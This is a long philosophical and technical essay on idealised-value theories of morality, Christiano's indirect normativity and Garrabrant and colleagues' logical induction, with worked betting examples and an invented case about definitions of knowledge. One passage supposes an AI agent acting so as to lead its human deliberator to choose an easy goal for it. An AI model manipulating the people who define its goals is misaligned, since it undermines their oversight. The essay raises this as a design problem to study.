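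A chess beginner who doesn't know the rule for castling has empirical uncertainty, which she can resolve by looking the rule up. A grandmaster who knows all the rules but not whether White can force a win from the opening position is logically uncertain, because the rules already determine the answer. A person who wonders what is right may be uncertain in both ways, because she can neither read off the computation in her own brain nor finish it. Yudkowsky accepts this and compares her to a calculator that has no access to its own transistors. So some of her uncertainty is empirical uncertainty about herself, whereas someone who wonders about the millionth digit of pi knows exactly which calculation she would have to do.

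### Ideal observers and ideal selves

Philosophers had already proposed that moral truths depend on how someone *would* react under better conditions. In 1952 Roderick Firth suggested that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The observer's description is the same whoever is speaking, so taking a pill that changes your values would not change what is right. In 1955 Richard Brandt objected that two observers who met all of Firth's conditions might still react differently.

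David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we were as fully acquainted with it in imagination as possible. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes he did not crave a drug does not value it. By "we" he meant the speaker and people sufficiently like her. On the simplest reading of this theory, if everyone took the pill, killing might become a value. Lewis considered preventing this by referring to the dispositions people actually have now, which is roughly what Yudkowsky does. He thought this made the worry harder to express but did not remove it.

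Michael Smith argued in 1994 that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, meaning that she had all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, had deliberated well, and had made her desires fit together. What her rational self would want her to do may differ from what her rational self would do. Smith borrows Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is furious at losing. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But as he actually is, he would hit his opponent if he got that close, so his rational self would want him to leave. Smith also thought that when we make claims about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things.

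| Account | What stays fixed | What the account idealises | If the idealised judges still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | The description of the observer, including her normal human nature | Knowledge, imagination, impartiality, calm and consistency | The definition gives no single verdict |
| Lewis | Our dispositions to want to want things | Imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question | Values differ from group to group |
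| Smith | The person's actual circumstances, including her weaknesses | Beliefs, deliberation and the coherence of her desires | There are no reasons of the kind that moral claims assume |
| Yudkowsky | The speaker's present values and the arguments that would move her | Factual knowledge, time to think and the arguments she has heard | The speakers mean different things by "right" |

The philosopher Toby Ord took Yudkowsky to be defending a theory of this kind, and suggested in a comment that "I should do X" meant "I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected this summary. He thinks someone who asks what she should do is asking how to save people from harm or help them enjoy their lives, not how she would behave. Ord then asked about Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to care about everyone's pleasure, and no further argument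 would change her mind again. Yudkowsky replied that her "should" refers to the result of extrapolating her values, which may well be to maximise everyone's pleasure, the same answer that Ord's formula gives.

The two accounts therefore differ less than Yudkowsky suggests, and mainly over which changes count as becoming better informed. He accepts changes that come from learning facts and rejects those caused by drugs, and he says this choice is itself a moral judgement made from his present values. Those values have to specify the extrapolation before it starts. He says that if the correct result were simply whatever that result approved of, the calculation would never finish or could produce anything. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the same idea and allows more time to consider arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". This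 restriction is sensible, but somebody has to decide which arguments it excludes. Yudkowsky also concedes that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead a person to different values.

Two other commenters thought Yudkowsky's position amounted to moral relativism. He regards it as objective but not universal. Each computation has a definite result, and he expects different people's computations to overlap a good deal because their minds are built alike. He does not expect any moral argument to persuade a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

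### Which computation a brain is running

A commenter on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* asked what would make it true that Bob has miscalculated rather than run a different computation from Sally. Yudkowsky says that a calculator hit by a cosmic ray errs because it departs from the computation its users had in mind. But nobody designed Bob to run a particular computation. The physical facts about his brain fit many descriptions, some of which treat his bad temper as a malfunction and others as part of how he decides what is right.

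The commenter also worried about stubborn people. Someone who has become immune to argument would apparently be computing his own morality perfectly, however inconsistent his views. Yudkowsky could say that idealisation removes the stubbornness, but he would then need a standard for what to remove, and Bob and Sally might reasonably choose different standards. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that the specification fixes the answers, because two idealisations of the same person could produce opposite answers about whether a lie can be kind.

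### A goal that nobody has calculated

One response is to choose an idealisation and write it down. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, did this for an AI system. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a system a procedure that would produce the right goal, instead of the goal itself. Christiano did not think his proposal was an adequate way to control AI. But he knew of no earlier goal that was precisely specified and would not obviously have terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions.

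He defines the goal as follows:

1. Data recorded from a real person's brain are used to pick out a mathematical model of it, which determines how that person would respond to any experience.
2. The definition describes an imaginary environment in which the modelled person has a powerful computer and centuries to think about what is good.
3. At the end she produces a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number according to how good it is. Whatever rule she produces is the system's goal, U.

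To define U, the programmers need only specify the data, the way of selecting the model and the environment. Nobody has to carry out this deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and extremely hard to calculate exactly. A logically omniscient agent would know U immediately, but a bounded agent can have the whole definition and still be uncertain about its own goal.

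An agent can act before the computation is run by estimating its output, U. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines U(w) as how good I would judge a possible world w to be after idealised reflection, and recommends the action with the highest *expected* U. Suppose an agent must choose between a dam that would flood an empty valley and a smaller power station. It is 70% confident that U is 0.9 for the world with the dam, and otherwise expects it to be 0.1. It is sure that U is 0.6 for the world with the power station. The expected U for the dam is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the agent builds the dam. If it thinks for longer first and its confidence falls to 60%, the dam's expected U drops to 0.58 and it should build the power station, although it has observed nothing new about the valley.

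The agent needs some basis for its 70%. People can predict that the deliberator would condemn torture without simulating centuries of her thought, and Christiano hoped that an equally intelligent agent could do the same. A critic imagined a definition of U that contained the brain data only in an encoded form, which would take an enormous search to reverse. People who knew how the data had been encoded could still be fairly sure that U counted torture as bad, but the agent could not work this out from the definition alone. The reply was that the agent could notice how well humans predict one another, and then copy their methods or ask them. This would reduce its logical uncertainty through observation, as when people look up a digit of pi.

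Christiano later acknowledged that an agent might become able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. The comparison with primes makes the task look easier than it is, because mathematicians can estimate the number of primes with the logarithm rule, but nobody has a comparable rule for estimating what people would conclude after centuries of reflection.

Another danger arises if the deliberator can think about the agent. A commenter under *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* suggested that the agent might behave in a way that led her to choose an easy goal. The agent would then resemble the odd calculator, because what it did would help determine what it was supposed to do. Giving the deliberator no information from the agent might not prevent this, because she has a powerful computer and could use it to predict the agent's behaviour.

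Christiano's proposal does not require U to be what "right" *means*. A commenter under *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* therefore preferred it to a newer proposal that relies on stronger assumptions about the nature of morality. The newer proposal is to work out what utility function a brain's own decision algorithm would reach if it made better decisions and avoided "unrelated distortions of value". Under *New metaethical AI summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, someone asked how to tell which changes were distortions, the same problem Yudkowsky faced with drugs and arguments. Christiano leaves most such questions to the deliberator.

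If the definition is complete and the deliberator eventually finishes, U is as definite as a digit of pi. But it is definite because Christiano stipulated everything it depends on, including whose brain to model and what the environment contains. A different brain might produce a different U. Someone who calculated U would know what the modeled person would conclude in those conditions, but could still reasonably ask whether that conclusion was correct.

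### Whether literary criticism is logical too

In *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), Wei Dai replies to Yudkowsky's claim that morality is logic. The claim could mean that a person's moral thinking follows an algorithm, which others can study by logical reasoning. Dai accepts this but objects that literary critics' thinking also follows an algorithm, and nobody calls literary criticism logical. A commenter had similarly objected in 2008 that everything minds do is computation.

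Dai contrasts both subjects with mathematics. Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they need not worry that someone will prove the opposite. But people constantly overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments. For all anyone knows, he writes, a person thinking about fairness is taking a random walk from one conclusion to the next.

Yudkowsky answers that he uses "logical" in a narrower sense. People reasoning about the physical world try to pick out part of the universe, while people reasoning logically use axioms to narrow down which abstract structures they are talking about. He admits that he has no axioms for morality, and that his own moral arguments appeal to unstated reasons for action which he hopes other people share. But he claims that these reasons have an *effective* description, one that somebody could write out and apply without consulting her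 own feelings, and that any idealised version of them would too. For example, a theory of fear is not effective if you can only tell whether something is frightening by seeing whether it frightens you.

Dai asked whether this means anything more than that moral thinking is an algorithm. If Yudkowsky instead meant that people's reasons for action are the axioms of a consistent system, Dai thought he was claiming far more than anyone knows. Dai also asked how the parts fit together, in particular what process eventually turns moral arguments and unstated reasons into a utility function.

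Yudkowsky's reply does add something, because it contradicts Moore, who held that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define, and anyone who thinks that people can recognise goodness only through a feeling that no description could replace. But it doesn't separate ethics from literary criticism, because a critic's reasons for preferring one novel to another may also have an effective description, and so may any idealised version of them. It also doesn't answer Dai's worry about random walks. Pseudorandom number generators follow effective rules, and the millionth number from one is as definite as the millionth digit of pi, but nobody would use that number to settle an ethical question. The computation view requires different reasonable ways of idealising a person's values to give the same answer, and the reply gives no reason to expect that.

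Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by comparing moral philosophers to the Pythagoreans, an ancient Greek sect whose members argued carelessly about whether irrational numbers exist but did not stop later mathematicians from making the subject precise. Dai replied that he had said only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality and that doing so might turn out to be impossible. He suggested that careful reasoning about which mathematical sets really exist might also be impossible. He added that people use a different kind of reasoning to make a concept precise than they use once it is precise. The Pythagoreans could not have proved that the modern definition of irrational numbers was the one they needed, even though mathematicians can now use it to prove things about those numbers.

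## How logical induction assigns probabilities to unproven statements

Good and Hacking left a reasoner free to give an unproven theorem almost any probability. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict her further by treating her probabilities as prices. If she gives a statement a probability of 0.5, she must be willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. They require that no quick betting method can win unlimited sums from her at limited risk. This requirement applies to her endless sequence of beliefs as a whole, not to her beliefs on any one day.

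### The definition

A *market* is a sequence of price lists, one for each day, that is computable, meaning that a single program can produce all the lists. The list for day n gives every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a price between 0 and 1. This definition doesn't require the prices to be sensible, so a market could price both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation at 0.9.

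A *deductive process* is a computable list of established sentences that grows from day to day and never loses a sentence. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem that has a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a deductive process to a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

A *world* makes every sentence either true or false. It is *propositionally consistent with the deductive process so far* if it makes all the listed sentences true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Such a world can be mathematically impossible. For example, the 87,653rd digit of pi cannot be both a 7 and a 3, but "it is a 7" and "it is a 3" are separate sentences, and these rules allow both to be true. A world in which both are true stays propositionally consistent until the deductive process lists something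 that excludes it. The definition avoids logical omniscience because, on any given day, a bet counts as won only if simple logic and the theorems listed so far show that it is.

A *trader* is a betting strategy. For each day it has a finite list of sentences and a rule for how many shares of each to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price cannot cause a sudden jump in an order. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit sentences like "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A share of that sentence is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at any other price would always profit. If its orders have to change gradually, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

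A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can compute its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. This limit rises each day, but when n is large it is too low to allow a search through 2ⁿ possibilities.

A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, which depends on which sentences are true. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds not yet ruled out on each day, is bounded below but not above. Suppose that a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, that a trader buys one share a day, and that the deductive process outputs the sentence on day 10. On day 9, the trader's nine shares are still worthless in some worlds, where it has lost $4.50. On day 10, it owns ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10 in every remaining world. Its net worth then grows by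 50 cents a day without limit, and it never fell below −$4.50.

A trader that keeps buying shares in a sentence that is never proved or disproved does not exploit the market, because there is always a world in which its losses keep growing. But a trader can sometimes profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, spending $5. If the deductive process then lists "A or B", at least one of them is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 even if neither A nor B is provable.

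A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a *logical inductor*.

### How a trader forces a price to move

Suppose a market keeps pricing sentences of a certain kind at 50 cents, although 90% of them later prove true. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process settles that sentence, and then buys a share in another. The trader gains 50 cents nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 50 cents, so it gains an average of 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.40 per share, or about $400 after a thousand settled bets. Early bad luck might put it behind for a while, but its losses are limited because it has only one bet open at a time and gains in the long run. It therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep pricing these sentences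 at 50 cents.

The price can't stop at 80 cents either, because a buyer would still gain 10 cents per share on average. If it stayed at 95 cents, a trader could sell shares instead, collecting 95 cents for each and paying out an average of 90. For any margin, some trader bets only when the price is further than that from 90 cents. If the price were that far off infinitely often, this trader would make unlimited profits. The price must therefore approach 90 cents, although the argument does not show how soon.

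This reasoning assumes that 90% of the sentences the trader *buys* turn out to be true. The trader skips many sentences while it waits for results, so those it buys might not be typical. There might also be a quick way to pick out a smaller group of which 99% are true. Another trader could then bet on that group and push its price towards 99 cents. The price settles at 90 cents only if no quick method of selection does better.

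### How to build a market that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every deductive process, some computable market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and they describe an algorithm that produces such a market.

The algorithm first needs a way to set prices that limit a single trader's profit. Suppose the trader bets on only one sentence. If it would buy at a price of 0 and sell at a price of 1, then at some price in between it does neither, because its orders change continuously with the price. If it would still buy at 1, the algorithm can set the price at 1, because a share never pays more than $1, so the trader cannot profit. Similarly, a price of 0 prevents a trader that would still sell at 0 from profiting. When the trader bets on many sentences, its order for one may depend on the prices of the others, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees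 that suitable prices exist for all of them at once. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, which limits its total gain to $1.

But there are infinitely many efficiently computable traders. The algorithm goes through a list of them, adding one each day to a large trader that combines their orders. It gives each trader a budget and scales back any order that could make the trader lose more than this in a world not yet ruled out. Since nobody knows in advance how much a trader will need to risk, the combined trader includes versions of each one with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Traders further down the list and versions with larger budgets get less weight, which keeps their total possible losses below a fixed sum. Each day the algorithm finds and publishes prices at which the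 combined trader makes almost no profit.

If some efficiently computable trader exploited the resulting market, one of its budgeted versions would gain without limit, even at its reduced weight. The other budgeted traders together could lose only a fixed amount, so the combined trader would also gain without limit. But the prices prevent the combined trader from ever gaining more than $1, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

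A simplified example with two traders shows how this market learns. Suppose one trader values a certain kind of sentence at 90 cents and, after weighting, orders 5 × (0.90 − price) shares. The other has half the weight, values the same sentences at 30 cents, and orders 2.5 × (0.30 − price), where a negative number means a sale. At 70 cents the first buys one share and the second sells one, so the algorithm sets the price there. If 90% of these sentences prove true, the first trader gains an average of 20 cents per share at the second's expense. Eventually the second trader uses up its budget and drops out, and the price rises to 90 cents.

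Poor strategies lose influence in this market much as poor hypotheses lose weight in Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction for which Wei Dai wanted a counterpart in philosophy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes logical induction as an early attempt at a version of Solomonoff induction that includes mathematical uncertainty.

### What happens to the prices in the long run

The theorems that follow apply to every logical inductor, not only the one this algorithm produces. They assume a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and a deductive process that eventually rules out exactly the worlds that are inconsistent with the theory.

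Under these assumptions, the price of every sentence approaches a limit, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues call *convergence*. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low, sell high, and gain more than 20 cents each time.

By *limit coherence*, the inductor's limiting probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. The inductor therefore approaches logical omniscience but may never reach it. Getting theorems alone to a limit of 1 is easy. A program could give every sentence a probability of 0, search through all possible proofs, and change a sentence's probability to 1 when it found a proof. But its probabilities would be useless as a guide to theorems it had not yet proved.

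A sentence's price approaches 1 only if the theory proves it, and approaches 0 only if the theory refutes it. This theorem is called *non-dogmatism*. To see why it holds, imagine a trader with $1 that buys one share of a sentence when its price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It can never lose more than its dollar. If the theory does not refute the sentence, there is always a world in which each share is worth $1, so if the price fell towards 0, the trader's possible net worth would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting price of a sentence the theory does not refute is at least C/2ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence and C is a fixed positive number. A very complicated sentence may therefore get a very low price.

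"Peano arithmetic is consistent" is such a sentence. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of it, but can become very confident about limited versions. For any computable function f, no matter how fast it grows, let the nth sentence state that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols. The probability the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n increases.

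### Prices that are right before the proof arrives

This last result follows from a more general theorem, *provability induction*. If a program can produce the nth theorem in a sequence in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the theorem's shortest proof is so long that the deductive process will not list the theorem for millions of years.

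For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program proves it for any particular input, but the running time increases enormously with each input. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is still short. Once n is large enough, the inductor gives this sentence a probability close to 1 by day n, long before anyone could finish running the program. The inductor may not be able to predict which output is correct, but its probabilities for the three possible outputs will add up to almost exactly 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one.

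Many sequences contain both true and false sentences, with no quick way to tell them apart. A sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if the long-run proportion of true sentences is p in every infinite selection that a quick method can pick out, even if the method uses the market's prices. If a program can efficiently write down such a sequence and the theory proves or disproves every sentence in it, then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p (the theorem *Learning pseudorandom frequencies*).

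The standard example uses the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at (4, 4) has too many digits to write out. Let the nth sentence state that the digit of pi at position Ackermann(n, n) is a 7. Each sentence is short, but calculating the digit soon becomes infeasible as n grows. If the digits at these positions are pseudorandom in the required sense, which nobody has proved, the inductor will price the nth sentence at about 10 cents on day n. Each price will eventually move to $0 or $1, because the theory settles all of these sentences. Good had to change his axioms to allow a probability of one tenth for such a claim, but in logical induction that probability follows from the requirement that nobody can exploit the prices.

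Forecasts are harder to judge when the sequence is not pseudorandom. Suppose that sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each group are either all true or all false, and nobody can predict which. A price of 50 cents for each sentence is sensible. But if a group of a billion turns out to be true, the forecaster has given a probability of one half to a billion true sentences. If the next group is false, her record swings the other way. The proportion of true sentences may never settle down, so her record can look bad even when she is doing as well as anyone could.

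*Unbiasedness from feedback* deals with this by considering only sentences that are far enough apart. The sentences come in a sequence, one for each day, that a program can write down efficiently, and the theory must prove or disprove each one. A quick method selects infinitely many of them, possibly using the market's prices. The selected sentences must all fall on days d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, spaced so that a program can work out whether each of these days' sentences is true in a number of steps at most proportional to the number of the next day in the list. Then the average difference between the prices of the selected sentences and their true values, 1 or 0, approaches zero. For example, if the method selects only sentences priced very close to 70 cents, about 70% of them will be true. Without such feedback, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average difference comes arbitrarily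 close to zero infinitely often, and it may be large in between.

### Trusting one's future beliefs

A mathematician who has worked on a conjecture for an hour usually expects to judge it better after a year. Proofs alone cannot justify this trust in one's future judgment, since a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor can still assign well-behaved probabilities to statements about its own future prices.

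Let f(n) be some day later than n, chosen by a rule that is quick to calculate. On day n, the inductor can assign probabilities to the nth sentence in a sequence and to the claim that the sentence's price on day f(n) will be above some threshold p. The *self-trust* theorem is that the probability of the sentence, given that its later price will be above p, is at least p in the limit as n increases. For example, if the inductor gives a probability of 0.5 to the later price being above 80 cents, it must eventually give a probability of at least about 0.4 to the price being above 80 cents *and* the sentence being true.

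The theorem requires that a program can write down the sentences efficiently and that a quick method, which may use the market's prices, can find the thresholds. Garrabrant and colleagues also blur each threshold slightly, so that a later price just above p counts only partly as exceeding it, because a sharp threshold would bring back the paradox of the sentence about its own price. The theorem applies only to later prices from the same inductor, so it gives no reason to trust beliefs that somebody has tampered with in the meantime.

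### The authors' own limits

None of these theorems gives a useful bound on how long prices take to become good. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market remains a logical inductor even if someone sets every price to zero on day 23. A trader can make only a finite amount of money from one day's mistakes, so the criterion allows any finite number of days with absurd prices. An inductor may give Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.98 today, but being a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that this number is reasonable.

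"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and the bounds on how quickly its prices converge are poor. It also has no way to prioritize the sentences that matter for a decision, whereas a person who must decide tonight whether a cipher is safe would want to concentrate on that question.

Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen properties that people have wanted from a good method of reasoning about logic. They designed their method to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and they prove that ten others follow. This is strong support for the criterion, because the other ten did not have to be added separately. But no computable method can have all seventeen. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a general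 claim, and would eventually check them all, should approach certainty that the claim is true. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic will violate this requirement, since non-dogmatism keeps the limiting probability below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave it unclear whether their method handles old evidence, the problem that Garber tried to solve by relaxing logical omniscience.

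Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the same work, add that how their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. Someone who saw a price rise from 0.4 to 0.6 would know that the balance of bets had changed, but this would not be an argument for the sentence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also points out that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner could achieve, and no practical estimate of how much computation the reasoner would need for a particular task.

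Logical induction remains a standard reference for this problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to what probability an agent should give a statement it has neither proved nor refuted. The survey raises the question in connection with FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it finds a proof, within a fixed budget, that the other will cooperate too. Without that proof, FairBot does not cooperate, even if the other program is very likely to.

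### Limited deduction and limited choice

Gaifman's later paper, *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), represents a reasoner's limited deductive ability by a restricted set of sentences. Her probabilities must obey the usual laws as far as she can check them within that set. She may violate an implication if the only argument for it passes through sentences she has not considered. As she considers more sentences, the requirements become stricter.

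This condition applies to the probabilities a person has at one time, given what she can deduce, and she can fail to meet it today. The logical induction criterion applies only to an endless sequence of probabilities, but it gives reasoners credit for noticing patterns they cannot yet prove.

Gaifman also cites the randomised tests for prime numbers that Robert Solovay, Volker Strassen and Michael Rabin devised in the 1970s. In Rabin's test, a program picks a random number smaller than N and uses it in a short calculation. If N is odd and not prime, at least three quarters of the possible picks will reveal this. The chance that such an N passes twenty independent rounds is therefore at most (1/4)²⁰, less than one in a trillion. Passing is excellent evidence, though not a proof, that N is prime. This evidence comes from random choices, whereas a logical inductor needs no randomness and can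 learn from how other mathematical questions have turned out.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices instead of probabilities. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. It estimates its reward in advance, and it considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

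1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it actually gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the rewards on those tests fall short of what it promised by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that an agent must repeatedly choose between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a very distant binary digit of pi. Ordinary decision theory says to calculate the digit and choose it if it is 1, which doesn't help an agent that cannot calculate it. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and predicts 0.6. Because this prediction is always correct, the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's own estimate of its reward must eventually be at least 0.6. To avoid overestimating, it must then receive at least 0.6 on average. If it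 cannot predict the digits better than chance, choosing them yields only 0.5 on average, so it must learn to take the sure reward almost every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises but cannot bid more than its wealth. The winner chooses the option, pays what it promised, and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore lose their wealth, like the traders that use up their budgets in a logical inductor. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so an unlucky start does not exclude it permanently. If all the hypotheses can be computed within a certain time, the agent needs only slightly more time.

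Oesterheld and colleagues report that choosing the option with the highest expected reward under a logical inductor's probabilities fails, because the agent would need reliable beliefs about what would happen if it took options it does not take. Their criterion instead uses only the rewards the agent actually receives. But they have not shown that it leads to coherent beliefs of the kind logical inductors have in the limit, and they leave open whether a modified version could.

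Neither theory determines what odds a person should accept on Goldbach's conjecture today. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could, and that the most one can require of a bounded agent is that it learns to choose well over a long series of decisions. Their agent may begin with quite uneven odds on the digits of pi, although even odds seem obviously right.

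## What happens when a philosophical question is given to a logical inductor

Knowledge and kindness don't appear in any of the theorems about logical inductors. To give an inductor a philosophical question, someone must first express it in a formal language and decide what will count as an established answer. An invented example helps show how far this approach can go and where it fails.

### A program that judges stories

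Let J be a program that simulates a person, Ann, as she thinks about a story, encoded as c, in which somebody believes something. After a fixed number T of steps of simulated thought, J returns 1 if Ann would call the belief knowledge and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows how to write J. But if Ann's concepts and dispositions fix her answers, as the computation view requires, then J's output is as definite as a digit of pi.

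Another program, B, returns 1 if the belief in the story is justified and true, and 0 if it isn't. B can read off whether the belief is true, but it needs a while to work out whether the believer's reasons are good. The old definition of knowledge now becomes a sentence about two programs. Call it A:

> A: for every story c, J(c) = 1 exactly when B(c) = 1.

The deductive process runs both programs on one story after another and lists each result as it gets it. It also lists what A implies about each story, for instance "if A, then J(Smith) = B(Smith)", where "Smith" is the code for Gettier's story about the job and the ten coins. It has to list these implications separately because A begins with "for every", and a world only has to respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

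| Day | What the deductive process has listed by then | Price of "J(Smith) = 1" | Price of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | B(Smith) = 1, and verdicts on 200 other stories, all of which fit A | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 150 | Verdicts on 40 more stories, about lucky guesses, all of which fit A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 200 | J(Smith) = 0 | 0 | 0 |

These prices are only illustrative. The definition of a logical inductor allows any prices on a finite number of days, so it does not require A's price to be 90 cents on day 100 or to reach zero by day 200.

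By day 100, a trader that bets on Ann's verdicts by following A has won every time, so A is expensive. Another trader can quickly tell from a story's code whether the believer was right by luck. In one story, a man backs the winning horse because of a dream. B has not yet shown that his reasons were bad, so the market still prices "J(c) = 1" at 30 cents. The luck trader sells one share of this and one for each of 39 other lucky guesses. Ann's verdict is 0 each time, so it earns 40 × $0.30 = $12. None of these verdicts counts against A, because none of the beliefs was justified. But the trader can now afford to bet heavily on a story in which the believer was both lucky and had good reasons. It sells shares of "J(Smith) = 1" until the price drops from 92 cents to 60.

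If A still costs 90 cents, a trader can sell a share of A for 90 cents, buy a share of "J(Smith) = 1" for 60, and keep the 30-cent difference. In every remaining world where A is true, "J(Smith) = 1" is also true, so the dollar the trader receives covers the dollar it owes. In worlds where A is false, it owes nothing. The trader gains at least 30 cents either way, and orders like this one continue until A costs no more than "J(Smith) = 1". The two prices could meet at various points, and in the table they meet at 60 cents.

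On day 200 the deductive process lists J(Smith) = 0. A is then false in every remaining world, so anyone who can sell it above zero makes a guaranteed profit, and its price has to approach zero.

### What the example gets right

The philosopher who trusted the old definition in 1962 looks reasonable here, and so does his change of mind. The cases he knew supported the definition but didn't prove it. Even after 240 favourable verdicts, a single contrary one was enough to refute it.

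The example also allows someone who has thought hard about lucky guesses to doubt the definition before hearing of a counterexample like Smith's. Garrabrant and colleagues have theorems that support this kind of learning. In one of their examples, a program returns 0 whenever a quicker helper program reports an error. A logical inductor learns the connection and makes "the program returns 0" at least about as probable as "the helper reports an error", even when it can't yet run the program. The luck trader uses luck the way the inductor uses the error report. If J returns 0 for every story in which the believer was lucky, and a quick program can write out one such story a day, then by provability induction the price of "J(c) = 1" for the nth story on day n must approach zero, however long J takes to run.

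Rival definitions can become more probable when A fails. Suppose that on day 150 the market prices the amended definition, which adds that the believer must not have reasoned through a falsehood, at 0.15. The amended definition implies that J(Smith) = 0, which has a price of 0.40 that day. Conditional on J(Smith) = 0, the amended definition therefore has a probability of 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning all of an inductor's prices on a new sentence in this way produces a logical inductor for a deductive process that includes the sentence. So an inductor can incorporate a new verdict much as a Bayesian would. The story about the real barn among painted fronts may later lower the price of the amended definition too.

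All this depends on four assumptions: Ann stops thinking at step T, her verdicts arrive fairly often, the established sentences never contradict each other, and J has an answer for every story. Philosophers can't count on any of them.

### Reflection without a deadline

The choice of T is arbitrary, and Ann's verdict may depend on it. She might call Smith's belief knowledge after an hour's thought, decide after a year that it isn't, and change her mind again after a century. People who define the right answer as the one she would reach on reflection usually mean the answer she would end up with, and no value of T captures that. A natural alternative is that Ann *settles on 1* if there is some step after which her verdict is always 1.

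| Sentence | Could running the program for a finite time establish it? | Could running the program for a finite time refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's verdict at step T is 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Ann's verdict changes at some step after T | Yes | No |
| Ann's verdict is 1 at every step after T | No | Yes |
| Ann eventually settles on 1 | No | No |

No finite record of Ann's answers can establish whether she settles on 1, because she may still change her mind later or stop changing it. Somebody might prove that she settles by studying her program, for example by finding that it cannot change its verdict after the millionth step. But there may be no such proof. If the axioms neither prove nor refute "Ann settles on 1", then by non-dogmatism the sentence's limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1, even if she does settle on 1.

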